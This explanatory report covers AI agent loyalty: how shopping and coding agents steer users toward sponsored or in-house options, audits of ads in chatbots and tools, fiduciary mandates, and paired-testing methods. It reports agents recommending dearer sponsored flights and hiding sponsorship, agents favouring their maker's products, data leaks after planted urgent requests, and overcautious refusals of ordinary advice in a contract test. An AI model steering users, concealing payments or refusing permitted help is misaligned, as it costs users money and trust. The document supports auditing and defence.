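# Whose interests an AI agent serves: checking loyalty, attesting objectives and the limits of fiduciary duty

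## The problem of an AI agent that serves someone else

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions towards a goal a person has given it. It can search shops, fill in forms, send messages and make payments. A person who asks an agent to find a laptop or book a flight also leaves it many small decisions about where to look, what to leave out and when to stop. The company that trained the model, the company that runs the service and the sellers all have a stake in those decisions. Loyalty here means putting the user's interests first, within the task given, when they conflict with another party's. Steering means moving the user towards an option because it benefits another party.

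The concern that an AI system might serve someone other than its user predates current AI agents. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) wrote about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which appeared to work for the user's convenience while also serving their makers' businesses. They called a system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones visible and put the user's interests first. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) analysed software that books and buys by itself, using the economic theory of the principal-agent problem and the common law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others.

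### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the party who delegates the "principal" and the party who acts the "agent". In Ross's (1973) model, each party has a utility function, which scores how good every outcome is for that party, and tries to maximize its expected score. The agent chooses the act, and the payoff is uncertain. Ross saw elements of this relation in practically every contract, including those between employers and employees.

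Differing interests would do limited harm if the principal could watch the agent. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) attributed the problem to unequal information, which he divided into two types. With hidden action, the principal cannot observe the agent's action *a*, only an outcome *x* that depends on both *a* and chance. The principal therefore cannot infer *a* from *x* with certainty. For example, a patient who recovers slowly cannot tell whether the physician was careless or the illness was hard to treat. With hidden information, the principal may see the action but not the facts on which the agent based it, and so cannot judge whether it was the right one.

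A shopping agent creates both problems. The user does not see the search or know which offers it turned up. Closer supervision would help, but a user who repeats the whole search to check it gains nothing by delegating.

### More than two parties

Arrow's simplest case has one principal and one agent, but Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, describe an AI agent as the joint product of several parties. The developer trains the underlying model, which sets its dispositions. The operator runs the agent for users, connects its tools and writes the system prompt, standing instructions that the user normally cannot see. One company may do both jobs, or a third company may host the model. Tool providers supply the search results and the payment service. The counterparty is the seller, platform or other agent that the user's agent deals with. The agent is supposed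 to serve only the user, who contributes a sentence or two of instructions.

AI agents differ from human agents in more than numbers. A developer shapes an AI agent's reasoning directly through training, whereas a seller can bribe a human buyer but cannot change how the buyer thinks. Outsiders can also influence an AI agent by planting instructions in a web page or document that it reads. Cheong and colleagues cite an experiment in which, with no payment involved, AI agents gave away 124 emails, including bank account and medical details, after someone other than the owner presented the request as urgent. Kolt adds that an agent can start other agents to do parts of the job, and it is unclear whether these should report to the agent that started them or to the human at the top.

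Aguirre and colleagues thought that an AI system could be more loyal than a doctor or lawyer, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. That may be true of the software, but the companies behind it have revenue to protect. Kolt finds only limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests, yet still doubts their loyalty to users because for-profit corporations build the most advanced ones. For the same reason, Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* treats the software and the organisation operating it as a single system and assesses their loyalty together.

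### Two laptops

For example, a user might ask an agent to buy a certain laptop for less than $500. Two sellers offer the identical machine. The first charges $425 and pays no commission, while the second charges $450 and pays the agent's operator $30 for the sale. If the agent buys from the second, the user pays $25 more, the operator gains $30, and the user may never learn that the first offer existed. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) uses these prices and describes an unspecified deal between the seller and the agent's company. The $30 commission is added here for illustration.

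Suppose the agent scores each offer as a weight *w* times the commission, minus the price. The first offer scores −425 and the second 30*w* − 450. A loyal agent has *w* = 0 and buys the first. The second wins once *w* exceeds 25/30, or about 0.83, so an agent that valued a dollar for the operator as much as a dollar for the user would buy the more expensive laptop. An agent with *w* = 0.5 still buys the cheaper one here, but with the same commission it would buy the more expensive one if the price gap were below $15. A single purchase of the cheaper laptop is therefore weak evidence of loyalty. Language models do not normally work through a formula like this, but an instruction in the system prompt to favour certain sellers can have much the same effect.

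Taking a commission is not disloyal in itself. If the operator passed the $30 on to the user, they would pay a net $420 and the second offer would be the better buy. Riedl and Desai likewise write that under a legal duty of loyalty, the benefits of the agent's actions go to the principal.

It also matters whom the agent works for. Riedl and Desai discuss an example from OpenAI's published rules for its models, in which an assistant declines to talk about a competitor's product and offers similar products from its own company's range. This is proper conduct for a shop's assistant, but it would be a betrayal if the agent were shopping around on a user's behalf.

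### What disloyalty is not

Agents also buy the wrong thing because they choose products badly. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) list 19 ways product advice can fail even without a sponsor. For example, if a parent asks for a six-seat "SUV or minivan", the model might consider only SUVs without saying so, or note the six seats correctly and then filter for five. In an audit of 3,129 car recommendations from seven models, they confirmed 34 that broke an explicit requirement about drivetrain or transmission, half of them from one small model. The true number may be much higher, since they could not verify most of the answers either way.

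A surprising recommendation does not show that the advice was bad, either. The models' picks matched any product named in online replies to the same request only 14.7 to 27.4 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of product. Yet when six models compared their own car picks with an alternative from those replies, without knowing the source of either, they consistently preferred the alternative in only 1.9 to 6.5 per cent of cases. This does not prove that the picks were good, because a model may have the same blind spots when it judges its picks as when it makes them. But an auditor needs more evidence than a mismatch with online replies before alleging anything.

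Errors that tend to benefit an agent's operator, or companies that pay the operator, should suggest disloyalty rather than clumsiness. This test can mislead, because language models also tend to favour popular products and those listed first, which can enrich a large brand that has paid nobody. An operator also has little reason to hurry to fix an accidental error that makes it money.

Some bad purchases result from the user's instruction. A user who says "buy the first one you find under $500" and gets the $450 laptop has no grounds for complaint. The instruction "buy it for under $500" is less clear. Read literally, it permits either offer, but a human agent must interpret instructions according to what the principal reasonably wants and, as Kolt notes, may not exploit a gap in them for a third party's benefit. A loyal agent would read the instruction as "buy it as cheaply as you can, and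 in any case for under $500".

Researchers disagree more about how loyalty relates to alignment, the general project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Aguirre and colleagues regard loyalty as one version of the alignment problem, but Riedl and Desai deny that the two are the same. Developers have largely settled on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and an agent that buys the $450 laptop has been helpful, stayed within the limit and done no apparent harm. Sally Hubbard's policy report for the Open Markets Institute, *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, also treats the question in its title as separate from alignment.

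Much of this dispute is about whose values alignment refers to. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that pays more for a phonograph because the seller campaigns against animal cruelty, a cause that the agent's training favours. The agent is aligned with its developer's values but fails its user. An agent can also serve its user at other people's expense. Aguirre and colleagues recount a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user has promised the same evening to his wife and to a visiting secretary-general, and the assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the visitor's plane. They reply that real loyalty would include the user's own regard for other people, within hard ethical limits. That is plausible for decent users but, as they admit, does not address users who are not. Separating loyalty from alignment is useful in practice because the laptop case is then a failure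 of loyalty, whatever values one thinks a model should have in general.

### The forms disloyalty takes

The most obvious way for an agent to serve someone else is to choose the more expensive laptop and pay for it. An agent that leaves the final step to the user can steer the choice more subtly. It can rank the $450 offer first, omit the $425 one, or mention both and describe the $450 one more warmly. It can also ask a leading question, such as whether the user would like the reassurance of a well-known shop, creating a preference that only the $450 seller meets. None of this requires a false statement. Cheong and colleagues report that in tests by Wu and colleagues, most of 23 models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents through omission, slanted framing and selective presentation.

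These methods differ in strength. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked the sponsored titles higher, 22.4 per cent picked one. With a chatbot that only showed them first, 26.8 per cent did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, 61.2 per cent picked a sponsored title.

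Two other forms harm the user before there are any offers to compare. The agent can leak data. If the seller learns that this user will pay up to $500, it has little reason to offer $425. The Open Markets Institute warns that an agent may know more about a buyer's willingness to pay than the seller does. The agent can also bargain weakly, accepting the first price when a firmer refusal would have lowered it. In both cases, the agent may then faithfully pick the best offer available.

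### Why the result reveals so little

The user receives a working laptop for $450, which is under the limit. The agent may have favoured the seller that pays, missed the cheaper offer, or met an error at the first shop's checkout. It may also have had a sound reason, such as the first seller's record of late deliveries. The user cannot tell from the purchase which of these happened, a problem Arrow calls hidden action, and cannot compare $450 with a price they never saw. For a standard laptop, the user could still check other prices afterwards, but for a flight whose price changes by the hour, or a negotiated contract, there may be nothing left to check.

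The e-book experiment suggests that most people do not notice when a chatbot steers them. Only 22.3 per cent of those whom the chatbot was actively persuading reported any bias. Those who did usually identified the right products, so the difficulty was in noticing the bias at all. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share reporting bias fell to 14.6 per cent, though the chatbot also persuaded fewer people. Satisfaction was not a reliable sign of unbiased advice either, since Salvi and colleagues found that people in the chat conditions were happier with the experience than those who had used the search engine. An explicit "Sponsored" label and an advance warning reduced the persuasion rate only to 55.5 per cent, a drop that was again within the range of chance.

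The stakes were low and the sponsored books were no worse than the rest, so the study does not measure how much steering harms people. It probably overstates how well users detect steering, because the participants had read the whole conversation, while someone who delegates a purchase outright may see only a receipt.

### Checking, commitment and legal duty

A user, or an auditor acting for many users, can check how an agent made its choice. The auditor can run the same purchase with and without the commission to see whether the choice changes, or ask for cryptographic proof of which program is running. Users can also counter some of the bias themselves through prompting. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a prompt of about thirty tokens removed the bias toward sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except where the product itself was harmful.

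The operator can commit in advance, either by giving up commissions altogether or by accepting a written mandate under which the agent must record every offer it finds, with a penalty if it does not. Such a commitment is meant to let the user rely on the operator's promise without having to catch each breach.

Legal duty matters when the other two have failed or nobody tried them. A human buying agent who secretly kept the $30 would breach the duty of loyalty and could have to give it up. This duty is awkward to apply to software. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and penalties designed for people will work on AI agents, and Cheong and colleagues observe that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. A legal duty can deter only if it falls on someone who has such things to lose. In the laptop case, that is first of all the operator that received the commission.

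## Finding out who can influence the agent and what its provider has promised

Checking an agent starts with finding out who could influence it. An auditor who suspects only the sellers may miss an operator that favours its own products, so it is worth listing every layer at which another party can act. Four layers cover most agents:

1. Training. The developer can give the model a leaning towards particular companies.
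2. The system prompt and surrounding software. The operator can favour a company in its instructions, its choice of tools or what it shows around the answer.
3. Tools and search results. The company behind a tool decides which offers reach the agent and in what order.
4. Counterparties' pages. Sellers can admit agents, block them or plant instructions for them.

For each layer, the auditor writes down who controls it, who pays whom and what the user can see. Control and payment need separate entries because they often involve different companies. In the laptop example, the operator writes the system prompt, but the second seller's $30 gives the operator a reason to favour that seller. The auditor should also note whether each entry comes from direct observation or from a company's statement. If neither is available, the auditor should leave the entry blank and add it to the list of things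 to test. A company's statement is good evidence of what it has publicly promised but weaker evidence of how its software behaves.

### ChatGPT and other shopping assistants

ChatGPT is a useful example because OpenAI has published a good deal about its advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By October, it offered them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that ad revenue in September was running at $1 billion a year.

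The ads appear only on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, they are labelled and placed below the answer. OpenAI picks the ad using the current conversation, "context hints" from the advertiser and, if the user leaves personalisation on, past chats. The user can open a menu on the ad to see why it appeared. OpenAI says that the ads run on separate systems, that advertisers cannot alter answers and that the model has no access to an ad unless the user shares it.

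*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Lurie and colleagues that found the ads where OpenAI says they are, below the response and separate from the generated text. The audit confirms the layout, but we still have only OpenAI's word that the ads don't influence the answers. In February OpenAI said it would show the advertiser most relevant to the chat first, but its help page now lists advertisers' bids as a factor too.

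A promise about ads does not cover a product recommendation that earns the company money in some other way. OpenAI's documentation for shopping in ChatGPT used to describe product results as neither ads "nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". OpenAI dropped the words about partnerships in November 2026, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For*, which relays a report by AI Visibility Journal. It kept the statement that the results are not ads and now refers readers to a description of how ChatGPT selects products and merchants. The change is not evidence that a partner has bought influence. OpenAI still promises generally that answers are independent and unbiased, but users can no longer cite a specific promise about partnerships.

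Sellers affect what ChatGPT can find. Digiday's *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers* reports that Amazon advertises on ChatGPT while blocking the programs OpenAI uses to read web pages. ChatGPT gets Amazon's prices from outside deal-tracking sites and sends users to Amazon's search results, where brands pay for sponsored listings. A user who follows such a link to a $425 laptop may first see a different laptop whose maker paid for the placement.

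For a user on the Free plan who asks ChatGPT to find the laptop, the list looks like this:

| Layer | Who controls it | Who pays whom | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI | Advertisers pay OpenAI, which says they cannot shape answers | OpenAI's published rules for its models, but not the training |
| System prompt and surrounding software | OpenAI | Advertisers bid for the space below the answer | The ad, its label and a reason for it, but not the system prompt |
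| Product search and other tools | OpenAI, and outside sources such as deal-tracking sites | Unclear, since OpenAI has reportedly dropped its statement about partnerships | The products shown, but not those left out |
| Sellers' pages | Each seller | Brands pay Amazon for sponsored listings, and Amazon buys ads on ChatGPT | The whole page, if the user opens it |

Gaps in disclosure matter more when the software also makes the purchase. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* describes an OpenAI product that acts without waiting for a request and, in the United States, can pay through ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI told Digiday that a dot might compare price, availability and reviews with the user's budget, but did not disclose how much weight each gets. OpenAI currently shows no ads in dots but has not ruled out adding them. It says that it does not use information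 from a user's dot to target ads elsewhere. An activity view lets the user follow a task and stop it, which a receipt does not, but it might not show the offers the agent rejected.

OpenAI is also bringing sellers' agents into ChatGPT. In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September 2026, it introduced Sponsored Agents, which a user can talk to after clicking an ad. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More* reports that businesses outside the United States can now create these agents. A sponsored agent works for the seller, so a user may talk to their own assistant and a seller's agent in the same app within a minute, and needs to know which one they are talking to.

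Google runs ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its AI-written search answers. Southern (2026) reports in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* that clothing and electronics attract most of them. Amazon has an assistant, Alexa for Shopping, and has launched Conversational Briefs, which AdExchanger says lets brands pay to affect relevant AI search outputs. If that description is right, brands can pay to influence the answer itself, which OpenAI says it does not allow. A user of Alexa for Shopping should ask Amazon whether these briefs feed into the assistant and whether it labels the answers they affect.

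### A preference in the surrounding software

Users have little idea how much the system prompt and the rest of the operator's software shape an agent's choices. An experiment on coding agents suggests that the effect can be very large. *The Quiet Bundling* (2026), published in the newsletter Free Systems, tested whether these agents favour their own makers' products. It used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line product, and GPT-5.3 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

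Each agent received 25 programming tasks that required a call to an AI model. The files contained no AI company's code, so the agent had to choose a software development kit (SDK), the ready-made code through which a program uses a company's models. In the first of three conditions, the agent chose freely. In the second, it saw a menu that described Anthropic's and OpenAI's SDKs in identical terms. In the third, the menu presented the rival's SDK as faster and better documented, with invented benchmark figures. Each combination of agent, task and condition was run five times, for a total of 750 runs.

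When choosing freely, Claude used Anthropic's kit in more than 80 per cent of runs, and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. When the menu described the rival kit as better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude still chose Anthropic's in 88 per cent of runs. When the researchers repeated the test with Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's programming interface, without Claude Code, the figure fell to 16 per cent.

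Both figures come from the same trained model doing the same tasks, so the gap of 72 percentage points must come from what Claude Code adds. The researchers suspect its list of "skills", one of which covers work with Anthropic's kit. The description of that skill only states when to use it, but in one run Claude cited it in its written reasoning as grounds for staying with Anthropic. The researchers don't report testing this explanation by repeating the runs without that skill. Training still plays a part, because it determines how the model responds to such a cue.

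A related test gave the agents 30 scenarios, such as certifying an election or examining a patent, and asked them to choose which AI model should act as evaluator. Even when the prompt recommended a competitor, Opus 4.6 chose itself in 92 per cent of runs inside Claude Code, compared with 7 per cent through the bare interface. In this test, the researchers had no reasoning that pointed to a particular cause. When they asked the agents to grade code and varied the stated author, however, neither agent gave meaningfully higher marks to code attributed to its own company.

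The bare-interface check covers only Opus 4.6, so it is unclear whether Codex's preference comes from training or from the software around it. The figures above are for models that now have successors, though the researchers say they replicated the work with the most recent ones. Claude's persistence may also have an innocent explanation, since the benchmark figures were false and Claude remarked in its reasoning that they seemed designed to push it towards OpenAI. The study did not measure harm, and a programmer who already pays Anthropic may be content with its tools.

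Auditors should test the product that people use, because someone who tested only the bare model would have concluded that Claude leaned towards OpenAI's kit.

### Paid results inside tools

An agent can also receive advertising from the tools it calls. Many agents connect to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server offers a tool, such as a product search, and the model determines when to call it and what query to send. The server's reply is added to the model's input. A tool provider can put paid products or links in that reply, and the user learns of them only if the model passes them on.

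Pouryousef and colleagues measured how often this happens. In November 2026 they compiled 332,130 server addresses from directories, certificate logs and other public sources, and 101,363 of them answered without a login. They sent invented queries to tools that only read data, then had language models use a written codebook to judge whether suspicious results were ads. They found evidence of advertising on 579 of the servers that answered (0.57 per cent), and 226 of those returned ads in reply to the queries. Only 52 of 122,656 downloadable tool packages served ads.

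These shares count every server equally, however much it is used, so a busy shopping tool counts the same as an abandoned hobby project. The researchers could not inspect another 159,724 addresses that required a login, and they regard their result as a lower bound. Even so, most tools probably carry no advertising at present. A shopping agent is more exposed to advertising than these shares suggest, because it calls the kind of tool on which a provider can earn commission.

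On about half of the 226 servers, the tool providers placed the ads, mostly as affiliate links, which pay the provider when a user buys through them. An affiliate link can sit on a result that the search would have returned anyway. It does harm if the provider starts leaving out shops that pay nothing, and the user could not tell this from the remaining results. On nine servers, the provider had inserted sponsored items, which can change what the agent receives and how the results rank. The researchers could not establish who had placed 41.7 per cent of the ads.

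The ads were poorly labelled. Of 6,499 ads, 9.3 per cent carried an explicit sponsored label and 30 per cent named the advertiser. These were two of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, and 42.2 per cent of the ads had none of the five. Almost two thirds of the links hid their destination, often behind a redirect on the tool provider's own site. Adding an intention to buy to an otherwise similar query substantially changed the ads the tools returned, on average, but not how each tool labelled them.

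The model can drop a label in the tool's reply when it writes its answer, so the user may not see it. In controlled tests, models told to favour a sponsor have concealed the sponsorship. Pouryousef and colleagues did not measure how often labels reach the user. They propose giving each paid item a standard field that names the advertiser, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The user's software would display this field whatever the model wrote. This would help with honest providers, but a provider that wanted to hide a payment could leave the field empty. The researchers suggest checking the declarations against the links, which often contain visible affiliate codes.

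An auditor can do some of this already by listing every tool connected to the agent and reading the tools' raw replies, where the operator's software shows them. An ordinary ad blocker is little help. EasyList, a widely used blocklist, matched only 4.5 per cent of the ad links, since most began on the tool provider's own site or went straight to a shop.

### What the providers' terms promise

The map tells the auditor who could influence the agent. The provider's terms may tell the user which influences the provider has agreed to resist. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood on 19 April 2026. He sorted providers into four postures:

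- Express disclaimer. The provider denies being the customer's agent or fiduciary, meaning someone with a legal duty to put the customer's interests first, or calls the parties independent contractors. OpenAI does this in its agreement for business customers and xAI in its enterprise terms.
- Implicit risk allocation. The provider does not deny such a role but puts the risk of relying on the product on the user, through accuracy warnings, "as is" clauses and limits on liability. All four consumer products fell here.
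- Silence. The terms contain neither a denial nor strong clauses of this kind. Greenwood found no good example.
- Express acceptance. The provider takes on defined duties, such as loyalty or disclosure of conflicts. None of the four did so.

Providers gave paying subscribers the same kind of warning as free users. Anthropic, for example, tells both groups not to rely on outputs or actions without confirming their accuracy. It caps its liability at $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater. That cap would cover the $25 overcharge in the laptop case, but Anthropic's terms contain no promise of loyalty that an overcharge would break.

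A reader can easily consult the wrong document. An earlier draft of Greenwood's work classed ChatGPT's consumer terms as an express disclaimer because of a clause that was actually in OpenAI's business agreement. Providers also revise their terms, so the survey describes them only as of its date. It covers companies that supply models or general assistants, but a shopping service built on one of those models has its own terms and may promise more.

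Greenwood argues that more companies could accept such duties, because firms that sell software to lawyers often do. In the United States, a lawyer who shares a client's secrets with an outside company may lose the legal privilege protecting those secrets, unless the company acts as the lawyer's agent. Software firms therefore agree to a limited agency role to win the business. This shows that a software company can operate under defined duties, but these duties are mainly about confidentiality. Keeping secrets does not reduce a legal software firm's revenue the way giving up sellers' commissions would reduce a shopping service's.

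### A written mandate for the laptop

The Loyal Agents Initiative has drafted two model documents for operators that want to accept duties by contract rather than wait for a statute. Its *Agent Fiduciary Contract v0.2* makes the operator, not the software, the user's legal agent. The operator agrees to carry out valid instructions, put the user's interests before its own, act with care, do only what the user has authorised and disclose conflicts. It must keep logs that show compliance, and it is liable for damage when the AI agent breaks the contract or exceeds its authority.

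The *Agent Authorization & Preferences File v0.1* sets limits on what an agent may do for a particular user. In the sample, the agent may buy from Apple and Amazon, must disclose the amount or percentage of any affiliate commission, and needs separate authorisation for a purchase over $200, as the laptop would. The sample also shows how hard such files are to write. One line requires confirmation for every purchase, while another lets the agent spend up to $50 without asking. If the agent bought a $40 cable without asking, both sides in a dispute could cite the file.

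Disclosure alone would not settle the laptop case, because an agent could announce the $30 commission and still recommend the dearer offer. A short mandate for this purchase, adapted from the two documents, could read as follows:

| Matter | Instruction to the agent and its operator |
|---|---|
| Task | Find one new laptop of the model I have named at the lowest total price, including tax and delivery. |
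| Limit | Spend less than $500. Add no warranty, subscription or accessory. |
| Loyalty | Act only for me. Give no weight to a payment from a seller to you, your operator or a tool provider, unless I receive it as a discount. |
| Disclosure | Before I approve, tell me the amount of any such payment and who receives it. |
| Choice | If you recommend anything but the cheapest offer, show me the cheapest one as well and give your reason. |
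| Record | List every offer you found, with the seller, total price, time and link. |
| Data | Tell no seller my limit. Give my address and payment details only to the seller I approve. |
| Approval | Buy only after I approve the seller and the price. This mandate ends after seven days, or earlier if I withdraw it. |

Under these terms, the agent should recommend the $425 laptop. It may propose the $450 one if the seller of the $425 laptop often delivers late, but the user then sees both prices, the commission and the reason. If the operator passes the commission on to the user, the agent should choose the $450 laptop.

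The record is the most useful part for an auditor. If an agent leaves the $425 offer out of its list, its account is incomplete, and someone who repeats the search soon afterwards may be able to show that. The omission does not prove disloyalty, however, because the search tool may never have returned that offer.

Pasting the mandate into a chat gives the model instructions but does not by itself bind the operator. Greenwood warns that a provider that publishes such a contract without making it part of its user agreement "is performing, not contracting". The operator's agreement also matters because a model cannot disclose a commission it has no information about, so the duty to disclose has to rest on the company that receives the money or connects the tool.

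### Testing an agent against its contract

Greenwood also tested whether a model would follow the duties when its system prompt included them. He wrote 47 scenarios, 40 for consumers and 7 for businesses, and described the right behaviour for each. Simple rule-based checks looked for specific features, such as a request for confirmation, and a second language model judged each response as a whole. The judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones.

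All seven failures were refusals. When asked the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, the agent replied that it was authorised only to carry out transactions with certain vendors. It declined to recommend a restaurant on similar grounds. The agent treated a list of permitted purchases as a list of everything it could do, which is a good reason to state in a mandate that searching and advising need no special permission. At least one of the failures is debatable, since the agent cited privacy when it declined to produce a credit report on a man called John Doe.

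The results show little about whether the agent resists sellers' money, because only two of the 40 consumer scenarios tested this. The agent passed both, but in one, a search for a television, it never explicitly disclosed the affiliate relationships that the scenario expected it to mention. The rule-based check recorded a clean pass, and the judge barely passed it, with a score of 0.50 out of 1. In another scenario, the right answer included disclosing a 5 per cent referral commission, but the data given to the check did not show any payment. An earlier version of the software recorded a pass because it detected no compensation. Greenwood corrected such results to "not applicable", which removed 38 consumer scenarios from the count for that duty.

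The confirmation check has a similar weakness. The agent passed it in all 40 consumer scenarios, but some, such as the Honda valuation, involved no purchase to confirm.

The test used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which wrote text but made no purchases. Current agents may refuse less often and may also be better at presenting a paid choice as a neutral one. Greenwood describes the results as a baseline for the method and has published the scenarios and code so that others can run them on real products. Those tests would need many more cases involving payments, each run with and without the payment.

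## Testing whether the agent steers its user

Once an auditor has listed the parties that could influence an agent, the auditor tests whether their money changes what the agent chooses. The usual method is a paired test, in which the auditor repeats the same purchase and changes only which option benefits the operator. If the agent buys the $450 laptop when its seller pays the operator $30, and the $425 one when nobody pays, the payment probably changed its choice. One pair is weak evidence because a language model can answer the same request differently each time, so the auditor runs both versions many times and compares how often the agent buys the $450 laptop in each.

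Researchers used this design to study discrimination long before AI agents existed, by sending employers paired job applications that differed in one randomly assigned detail. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) applies the design to hotel advice. Random assignment lets researchers identify what caused a recommendation, which they cannot do from ordinary recommendations alone because the hotels also differ in quality and demand.

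### Setting up the pairs

For the laptop, a paired test could run as follows:

1. Write one request and one list of offers, and use the same wording throughout.
2. Prepare three versions: nobody pays the operator, the $425 seller pays, or the $450 seller pays.
3. Shuffle the order of the offers in every run, so that position cannot explain the choice.
4. Start each run in a new session, so that the agent has no memory of the last one.
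5. Record which offer the agent chose, which offers it mentioned and whether it disclosed the payment.
6. Compare how often the agent chose the $450 laptop in each version.

The version without a payment gives the baseline. The other two versions distinguish a bias towards sponsors from a bias towards a particular shop. If the agent picks the $450 seller in 30 per cent of runs regardless of who pays, it may be favouring a well-known name rather than a sponsor.

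A fixed list of offers tests only the agent's final choice. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* isolates that choice because the search before it is opaque, differs between providers and changes over time. An agent could pass such a test and still steer its user if its search tool never returns the $425 offer. The auditor should also run some tests with live search and compare the offers the agent finds with those found by hand.

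The test can also measure how strong the influence is. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) puts a price on the badges and endorsements that sellers attach to their products, using 113,472 trials with seven models. The same method works for commissions. If the auditor widens the price gap between the two laptops step by step, and the agent stops preferring the sponsored one when the gap reaches $15, then the $30 commission counts for as much as $15 of the user's money. That is a weight of *w* = 0.5 in the earlier formula. The result may not carry over to other kinds of influence. Jev, a model in the study that outputs a probability for each choice instead of text, resisted most cues but remained susceptible to the strongest claims about a product's popularity.

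### How many runs are enough

If an agent's true rate of steering is *p*, the chance of seeing no steering in 100 runs is (1 − *p*)^100. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.03, so 100 runs without steering still allow a true rate of about 3 per cent. At that rate, a service that handled a million such purchases would have 30,000 users overpaying by $25 each, or $750,000 in total. For all but very short tests, the highest rate that a clean test allows at this 5 per cent threshold is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

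| Runs without steering | True rate still allowed, at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Comparing two rates usually takes more runs. Suppose two sellers offer the same laptop at the same price. The agent picks each half the time when neither pays, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 60 per cent when one of them does. The number of runs needed in each version is roughly:

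n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, n is about 385 runs per version, or 770 in total. With only 100 runs per version, an observed gap of 10 points would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the auditor could not rule out chance.

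Repeating one laptop purchase 385 times shows how the agent handles that purchase but gives little evidence about how it books flights. Spreading the runs over many products and sellers is better. Even then, a test of ordinary purchases can miss a loyalty that appears only under rare conditions.

### Who can run the test

The operator is in the best position to test for steering because it can switch a payment on or off, read the system prompt and see the raw replies from every tool. But it also profits from the steering, so outsiders have little reason to trust its results unless they can repeat some of the runs.

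An outside auditor can access the model through its API, write a system prompt that names a sponsor and run thousands of trials. This shows how readily the model steers users when an operator asks it to, but not whether any operator does. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most research on AI shopping advice uses APIs and researcher-written queries rather than the products consumers use. The coding-agent experiment described earlier showed how much the surrounding software can change the outcome.

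Testing the live product is harder because the auditor cannot turn the commission off. The auditor can check whether recommendations change when a seller joins or leaves an affiliate programme, though prices and stock may change in the same week. The auditor can also try to judge from the conversations alone whether the operator has given the model a hidden goal. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) treats this as a classification problem and builds a dataset of 15 models for it. An operator that wanted a credible audit could make testing much easier by providing a test account that lets the auditor turn sponsorship on and off.

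A user can't change the payments and will rarely have the patience for more than a few runs. Five clean runs would still be compatible with steering in 45 per cent of cases. The user is better off checking the purchase at hand. They can paste the offers in a different order, put the same request to an agent from another company, or look up the price. Agreement between two agents is reassuring only if the same seller isn't paying both operators.

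### What 23 models did with a sponsored flight

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models from seven families. Each model played an assistant on a flight-booking website, with a system prompt asking it to favour certain sponsoring airlines. It had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a cheaper, non-sponsored one to a user who wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai. Sponsored flights were priced at $1,200 to $1,500 and the others at $500 to $700, so the sponsored flight often cost more than twice as much, though the researchers call it nearly twice as expensive. They picked the sponsors at random in each run to even out the effect of the airlines' reputations, and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

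Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight that had no sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and the researchers recorded how often they failed to say that it was sponsored. The rates for five of the newer models, averaged over types of user and reasoning settings, were:

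| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship of an alternative it brought up |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

The model that steered users least was the least open about sponsors, and the one that steered most was the most open. An auditor who recorded only one of these behaviours would therefore rank the models wrongly on the other. On average, the models hid sponsorship 65 per cent of the time and the price 21 per cent of the time. Mostly older or weaker models hid the price. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, so fact-checking the agent's claims would not have exposed the steering.

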